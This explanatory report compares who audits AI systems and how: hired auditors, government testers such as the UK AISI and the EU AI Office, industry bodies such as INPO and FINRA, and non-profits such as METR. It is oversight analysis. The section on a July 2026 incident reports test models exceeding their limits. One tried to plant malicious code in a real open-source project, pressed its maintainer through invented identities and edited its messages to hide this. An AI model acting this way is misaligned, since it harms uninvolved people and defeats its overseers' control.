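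A missing report is the most basic warning sign. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 New York reports from 2023 but found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use. In the EU, the shopping platform Temu and the pornographic site XNXX had not published their audits when the other second-year reports came out in late 2025. Readers can notice these gaps in the EU because it publishes a list of the platforms that must have an audit, but New York has no such list of employers.

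Some reports contain data that have little to do with the company. One New York auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which would show equal treatment of all groups whatever the tool did. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in reports from different employers that used HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, probably because the employers relied on the same pooled data. The rules allow this, but a JetBlue applicant cannot tell how much of the report is about JetBlue.

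An auditor's verdict can also be more confident than the evidence behind it. One auditor in New York declared that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. In the EU, a report can similarly mislead if it is positive on routine duties, such as providing a point of contact, but gives no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

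## Government agencies as auditors

A platform that dislikes its audit firm can hire another one the next year, as X did, but a drug company cannot replace the FDA, because American law gives that agency alone the power to approve new drugs. Several governments now test frontier AI models, but most have much weaker powers over those models than the FDA has over drugs.

### Drug approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first convince the FDA that the drug is safe and works. The company produces nearly all the evidence. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, applies to begin human trials, and then usually runs trials in three phases, from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA can halt a trial if it thinks the risk to patients is too high.

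The company then submits its results, including data on individual patients. FDA physicians, chemists and statisticians review them, and the statisticians can rerun the company's analysis. Inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials, where they can compare patients' records with the data the company submitted. The agency may also consult a committee of outside experts before approving the drug or sending the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The company may not sell the drug without approval.

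Because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, it doesn't have to prove the drug is dangerous. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was thin and kept asking for more, although the company repeatedly pressed her to approve the drug. While she waited, doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey had withheld approval without discovering this danger herself. An AI evaluator that cannot block a release has a harder job, because it must find the danger and then persuade the developer to act.

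Industry fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of the money for its work on human drugs. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, when reviews often took about two years. A company now pays more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data. The fee does not depend on approval, and the company cannot choose a more lenient agency, so the fee creates less of a self-interest threat than a hired auditor's fee does.

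The fees still give the industry some influence. Every five years, before Congress renews the programme, the FDA negotiates its terms with drug companies, including deadlines for reviews. The agency aims to decide on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data. One possible explanation for the finding is that reviewers who run out of time give the company the benefit of the doubt.

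When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports with the trade secrets removed. Outside doctors can read what worried the reviewers and where they disagreed. In 2025 the agency also began publishing its refusal letters, which it had previously kept confidential.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of airliner before airlines can fly it, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This saves public money and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that did these checks, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

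Boeing wanted its 737 MAX to handle so much like the older 737 that pilots would not need expensive simulator training. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Of the 87 plans for showing that the aircraft met the rules, the FAA had delegated 79 to Boeing by November 2016. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017.

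In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had, and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

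In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. These employees were judging their own company's work and depended on the company for their careers, so they faced the self-review and intimidation threats in IESBA's code. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and by penalising managers who interfere with them.

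The FAA could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but it no longer knew enough to see why it should. A government that reviewed only a developer's own summaries of its tests could easily end up in the same position. The FDA also relies on companies' evidence, but its own staff reanalyse the data and inspect the places it came from.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or block a release, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations".

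Unlike the FDA, AISI produces much of its own evidence. Its staff test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help with chemical or biological weapons, or escape the control of its operators. Developers often switch off some of their safety filters for these tests so that AISI can see what the model can do. AISI also argues that a state body can use its expertise in national security to judge the risks. A private tester, for example, may not know which of a model's correct answers about a toxin would help a terrorist most.

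The institute publishes many results and names the models. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This is some evidence that AISI will criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. AISI does not need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 it found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But no law requires AISI to publish its results, so outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

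The developer also decides which version of a model AISI gets to test. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary from May 2026, notes that the early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that AISI first reviewed differed substantially in ability from the final one. A customer who reads that a government institute tested a model should check whether the institute tested the version on sale.

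### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 one of AISI's tests led an AI model to attack people who had no part in the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two "cyber ranges" (simulated computer networks) by having seven models try to break into them. A typical task was to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models access to the real internet so they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off.

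In 10 of the 122 runs, models acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

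The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour. It had no system for watching the models as they worked. It also found that in some runs a mistake in the instructions had made it appear, wrongly, that the model could not solve the task without exceeding the intended limits. AISI had considered the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

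AISI investigated first. Anthropic then did its own analysis, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. A second AISI team asked whether the model had thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

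With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every observed run, although when asked separately it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional is therefore unlikely to explain everything the model did. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would harm real people.

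Both investigators had a stake in the outcome. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had made the model, so each would look better if the fault lay in the other's work. Järviniemi and colleagues say the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings, yet each organisation called the other's report independent. The arrangement did have benefits. A few researchers on each side could read the complete records, and AISI published an account that embarrassed it.

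AISI said in August that it also planned to have METR do a third-party review. It was still sharing the records with METR when the second AISI team reported in October. METR had not built the model or run the test, though it has a team working inside Anthropic.

After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring with support from the government's National Cyber Security Centre. The pause shows a risk of relying on one public tester, since a fault in its laboratory can delay checks on several companies at once.

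### The US center and the unpublished framework

AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major models before and after release. Later that year, it and AISI published evaluations of one model from each company. In July 2026 the two bodies jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was less capable of carrying out cyberattacks than the best closed American models.

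The center has since lost much of its visibility. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear officials there could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

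Security agencies have a large role in a separate process. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop secret tests for identifying such models, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the government may get access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences or permits, so it gives the government no power to block a release (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026).

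The administration finished the framework on time and briefed leading companies on it on 4 August, but did not publish it. Semafor reported that the companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, learned some of its contents from people familiar with it. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but one of her sources said it did not clearly define either term. Under the framework, developers should submit a version close to the one they plan to release, which would reduce the problem AISI had with Mythos Preview. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews the model.

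Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This leaves out Chinese models that worry Washington, and it could hurt smaller American developers if customers come to prefer models that look government-approved. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help entrench them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

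The government could keep the test questions secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass, and still publish which models it reviews, who reviews them and what happens after a bad result. Without this information, a hospital can't learn much from knowing that a model was reviewed. Because the process is voluntary, the developer may have ignored serious warnings without breaking any rule.

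### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including the requirement that developers of the most powerful ones assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks.

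The office normally first asks a developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a danger. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

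A developer can release a model in the EU without the office's approval. But if the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Act protects trade secrets and does not require the office to publish its evaluations, so a developer could change its model after a critical evaluation without its customers learning why.

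| Body | Is access voluntary? | What does it publish? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (new drugs) | No | Reviews of approved drugs, and refusal letters since 2025 | Yes |
| UK AISI | Yes | Many evaluations of named models, but with no legal duty to do so | No |
| US CAISSI and the June 2026 framework | Yes | Some evaluations until mid-2026; the framework is secret | No |
| EU AI Office | No | No duty to publish evaluations | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

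### National audit offices

Governments use AI as well as test it, and a ministry that checks its own software is a first-party auditor. Most countries have a national audit office that can check the software from outside the ministry. These offices traditionally examine how the government spends public money, and they have a legal right to see its records. They usually report to parliament and publish what they find.

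In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, for example to help assess applications for benefits or to predict where crimes would happen. It checked who was responsible for each algorithm, the quality of its model and data, and its privacy, security and ethics. The year before, the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that selected people for checks.

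Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had faults ranging from poor control over how well the algorithm worked to a risk of bias or unauthorised access. The police, for instance, did not check whether their crime prediction system was biased. If such a system sends more officers to one neighbourhood, they may record more crimes there, and those records can make the neighbourhood look even more dangerous. A police force may not notice this, because each new arrest seems to confirm the prediction.

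The Court could not order the police to change the system, but it could tell parliament and the public about the fault. In 2024 it asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. A national audit office would find it harder to examine a model that a ministry rents from a private developer, because the office's right to see government records does not necessarily extend to the developer's records.

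The Court's board members hold office until they retire, so a minister who dislikes a report cannot dismiss them. AISI and the EU AI Office have no such protection because both sit inside the administration. Britain's National Audit Office can examine how AISI's parent department spends its money, but that is different from checking whether AISI's tests of AI models are sound.

### Politics, secrecy, pay and delay

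A government agency does not have to win developers' business, so it avoids the main weakness of hired auditors. It can still have reasons to go easy on developers. The department that runs AISI also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission supervises mostly American companies while it negotiates trade with the American government. The White House would rather the industry police itself, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

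Political pressure can also make an auditor too harsh, for example on a foreign company or one that has criticised the president. The American government would have welcomed the joint finding that Kimi K3 was behind American models. The finding may still be right, and the British institute's part in the work makes it more credible, but a government's finding deserves more weight when it is inconvenient for that government.

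Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. If the FDA's leaders overrule their own scientists on a drug, the published reviews may reveal the disagreement. If White House officials softened a secret CAISI report, the public would have no way to know. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists argues that people should not have to accept AI's important outputs entirely on faith in institutions. The same applies to a secret government review of a model. Officials could at least publish their conclusion, the version of the model they tested and what they did not test.

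Public bodies also struggle to pay for the people they need. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Even if it spent everything on staff, it could employ only 40 people at $250,000 each. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public auditor of advanced AI might need hundreds. Frontier developers can offer a good engineer several times a government salary, so officials who test a company's models may hope to work there later. Cooling-off periods would reduce this conflict of interest but could also make government jobs less attractive to specialists. Curi notes that Paul Christiano, formerly a senior official at the US institute, recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

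Delay is the main argument against giving an AI agency the FDA's power to refuse approval. Major models come out about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, so two or three generations could come out during a ten-month review. The American framework's 30 days are more realistic but may be too short to discover a danger that appears only after weeks of use. An agency could test early versions during training, check the final version for a few weeks and continue testing after release. It would then need a power like the Commission's to order a withdrawal. Even that power would not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

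## Industry bodies as auditors

If frontier developers jointly funded one auditor, it could pay specialists far more than a government institute can, and no single developer could fire it over a harsh report.

An industry body can charge its members by a formula, such as one based on the number of sites they run, so that the fee does not depend on the findings. A board appoints the director and approves the budget. If members' executives fill the board, the companies control the auditor jointly, though no single company does. They have good reason to let it be strict with a careless member, because one company's accident could lead to new laws for all of them, but less reason to let it criticise a shortcut they all take. Board members from outside the industry can press for that criticism if they have enough votes.

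The body also needs some power over its members. It can warn, fine or expel a company, but expulsion is only a penalty if the company loses something it needs, such as insurance or permission to trade. Otherwise a company that expects a bad report can resign.

### How the British Safety Council earns its money

Mökander and colleagues give the British Safety Council as their example of an industry body. Membership fees made up less than a quarter of its £10.7 million income in 2024, according to its *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements*. Training brought in £4.2 million, audits and consultancy £3.1 million, and membership, events, awards and publications together £2.4 million.

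The British Safety Council is a charity with 11 trustees, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees British Safety Council*. Companies order the council's main audit, the *Five Star Occupational Health and Safety Audit*, for themselves. The auditors read the company's documents, interview staff, inspect the site and award up to 4,500 points. The council tells customers that a good result can help them win contracts.

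This makes the council a hired auditor in most respects, with some of the same conflicts of interest. It sells consultancy as well as audits, and helps clients with four stars reach five. Developers who want a shared auditor need a different model.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had shown them how much they depended on one another. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that federal law in effect made the plants each other's insurers, because all of them must help pay if an accident at one causes enough damage.

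INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Its 22 members include every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues, based on how many sites and reactors each has, provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. The board consists of INPO's chief executive and those of its members. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the members' chief executives "expect us to be demanding of their performance".

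Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, and every second visit is a full review by 18 to 25 people. They watch the staff at work, look for signs that other priorities are coming before safety, and put control room crews through simulated emergencies. The inspectors give the plant a score from 1 to 5 and explain their findings to the company's chief executive in person.

Many of the inspectors work for other nuclear companies. Members lend INPO about a third of its technical staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Someone who runs a similar control room knows which shortcuts a tired crew is likely to take. But an inspector may go easy on colleagues who could soon inspect her own plant.

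If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the member's chief executive, then with its board, and as a last resort INPO can suspend the company. Members also face financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer receives the inspection reports and the results affect their premiums. Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

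INPO keeps the reports and scores confidential, even from people who live near the plants, because it believes plant staff would otherwise speak less frankly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, does its own inspections and may observe some of INPO's if the plant's owner agrees. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules that the company does not report, INPO must make sure the commission finds out.

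The commission's power to close a plant has mattered a great deal. For years, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting it to change. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant shut after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left.

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to INPO and how much to the commission. Both have missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO began special inspections for this kind of corrosion in 2003.

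### FINRA and the brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerages, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. Its member firms fund it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm can no longer do that business.

FINRA gives outsiders more power than INPO does. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them and hears appeals against its decisions. FINRA also tells the public more. Its routine inspection reports are confidential, but it publishes disciplinary decisions, and investors can look up a broker's record for free.

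FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which cost investors billions of dollars. Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. FINRA said the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings. An AI self-regulator could have a similar blind spot if, for example, it could inspect the models a developer sells but not those the developer uses only internally.

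### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a shared safety programme, Responsible Care, with almost no sanctions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989 and required all its members to take part. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

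King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) explains that the programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody had to verify their reports. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

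King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996. The data came from a federal register where factories must report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry, and combined the results for each company.

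By this measure, members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

The study found no sign that Responsible Care made members cut emissions faster, but it does not prove that the programme slowed them down. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This stricter test could easily miss a real effect, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier. The programme may have done more to prevent accidents, which the study did not measure.

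A programme without sanctions can attract companies that want to hide a poor record behind a respectable name. Others may adopt the codes on paper and leave the expensive work to their competitors. In 1990, a customer who took membership as a sign of a cleaner company would have been wrong on average. King and Lenox suggest that such programmes need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who understand the industry but have no stake in the result. By 2002 the chemical industry had moved in this direction by adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

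### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it. The forum publishes advice on managing risks, supports safety research and helps members share information about threats.

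There is no public sign that the forum audits its members. It does not publish scores or report whether a developer has followed its advice. Membership is voluntary, no government body supervises the forum, and a developer that left would lose little beyond the shared information and some goodwill. This makes the forum more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO. Membership in the forum is therefore not evidence that anyone has checked a developer's models.

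### Proposals for an AI self-regulator

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger body. Developers would fund it, and a board of independent technical experts would oversee the testing of their models. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC would supervise the new body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) noted that it was unclear which tests the administration wanted or who would pay for them. Under the looser White House accord in September, the developers set standards together but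 each hires its own auditor.

Supporters mainly argue that a private body could hire better people and act faster than an agency. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He adds that a private board might be better protected from politics, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the board. Supporters also think a self-regulator would be better than improvised decisions. Earlier in 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and lifted them only after informal negotiations.

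Critics expect the largest developers to capture the body and write rules that suit them. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, an article in favour of the idea, replies that these companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. But FINRA's critics doubt that self-regulators are that open. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), which supports the plan, notes that an earlier article in the same publication called such bodies "opaque" and "unaccountable".

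The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds. American courts limit how far the government may hand its powers to private bodies, so a public agency must have the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI self-regulator might likewise need an agency's approval before taking its strongest measures, which would make it slower.

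Thomas tries to limit capture through the board's design. Independent governors would outnumber those from the industry by two or three, and any new governor would need majority support from both groups. The supervising agency would decide which developers must join, because existing members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular danger by a deadline and write the rule itself if the body failed to. Requiring industry governors to approve the independent ones may be the weak point, since it lets developers block anyone they expect to be tough.

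### When industry bodies have worked

INPO and FINRA have power because their members would lose a lot by leaving. A developer can currently leave any AI industry body and go on selling its models. Congress could make membership compulsory. Thomas suggests that until it does, the government could buy AI only from developers that comply with the body's standards.

Both bodies also have a public regulator behind them that can act when they do not. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King adds that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance and a forum where members can revise the rules. The American government's AI centre would need legal powers and more staff before it could act as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom.

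An AI industry body would find it harder to copy INPO's use of peer inspectors. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for them to help one another. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see secrets worth billions of dollars to her employer, and might gain from delaying a rival's release. An AI body would probably need permanent staff, with long cooling-off periods before they could join a developer.

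Because there are so few developers, each would also have leverage over an auditor they funded. If six of them split a budget the size of INPO's equally, each would pay about $18 million a year, and the auditor would lose a sixth of its income if one left. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing almost any one of them would have little effect on its income. Thomas would reduce this leverage by collecting the money from companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers.

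A shared auditor that met all these conditions could still be of little use to a hospital choosing an AI model if it kept its findings as secret as INPO does. It could instead keep the details of its inspections confidential and publish each developer's score.

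## Non-profit auditors

A non-profit funded by donors can examine a company without selling it anything or waiting for it to join a scheme. Some non-profits test products without asking the company. Others work by agreement with a developer, which can show them far more but can also withdraw their access.

### Audits without the company's consent

ProPublica, a newsroom that depends mainly on donations, studied COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting who will reoffend, without needing the company's permission. Its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, then checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

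Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Researchers later proved that a score generally can't pass both fairness tests if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Uninvited auditors choose their own criteria, so the company can always answer that they chose the wrong ones. Two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS if they received a written warning about its limits.

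Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had more effect on the companies it named. Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the non-profit Algorithmic Justice League. She and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used the photographs to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. The worst product misclassified 35 percent of the darker-skinned women, while no product misclassified more than 1 percent of the lighter-skinned men.

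All three companies released new versions within months. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 percent to under 2 percent. They also tested Amazon's product, which nobody had put through this test before, and it misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Companies may mainly fix the faults that outsiders publicly blame them for. But Amazon's product may have been improving too, since there was no earlier result to compare.

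These two audits are famous partly because people reacted to them, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens after an audit. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022 by going through computing conference proceedings and searching two large databases for words such as "audit" and "bias". They counted a study only if it evaluated a specific system and aimed to hold someone to account. For audits outside universities, they picked examples from journalism, civil society, government, consulting and law firms, and read the auditors' reports and websites. They checked whether the audits had led to changes such as a redesigned product, a recall or a ban.

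Birhane and colleagues say that AI audits lead to action only in some cases, which they call "fairly uncommon", and that audits in older fields do so more consistently. Their sample may understate how often academic audits lead to action, because it leaves out general science journals. In 2019, *Science* published a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showing that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals underestimated how ill black patients were. The algorithm's maker then worked with Obermeyer's team to reduce the bias. Birhane and colleagues selected their examples from outside universities, so these cannot show how often such audits succeed.

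Birhane and colleagues note that uninvited auditors have no legal protection if the company retaliates. In 2021 the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using software installed by about 1,500 volunteers to study which posts Instagram showed people. It ended the project after what it described as a threat from Facebook, Instagram's owner. Facebook said it had not intended to sue.

### Who pays a non-profit auditor

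An auditor needs the developer's agreement to see a model before its release or to learn how it was trained. Grants and donations could still fund such an auditor, as Mökander and colleagues suggest, but the Rainforest Alliance is a misleading example of this. It writes standards for farms that grow crops such as coffee and cocoa, and authorises outside certification bodies to inspect them. The farm or trading company chooses and pays one of these bodies, so the inspector is a hired auditor. The alliance used to audit forests itself, for a fee, but handed that business to NEPCon in 2018. Companies that buy the certified crops pay the alliance a royalty based on the amount, so it earns more when farms sell more of them.

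METR comes closer to the idea of a non-profit auditor. It tests whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be less strict about employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated series of forum posts, that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, if such donations made up less than half of its funding.

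METR now lists foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds among its donors, and earns a little from advising the EU's AI Office. Its first large donation, $17 million according to Longterm Wiki, came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend far more than that on embedded evaluation.

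Donations can also create conflicts of interest. METR receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. AISI is another donor, so METR would be judging one of its own funders in its planned review of the July 2026 incident. Neither tie proves that METR is biased.

METR also accepts free use of developers' models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Testing a closed model takes a lot of tokens, and if METR had to buy them, its donors' money would go to the companies it was examining. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. Tokens used this way are harder to distinguish from a gift, because they save METR money even when it is not evaluating the company that supplied them.

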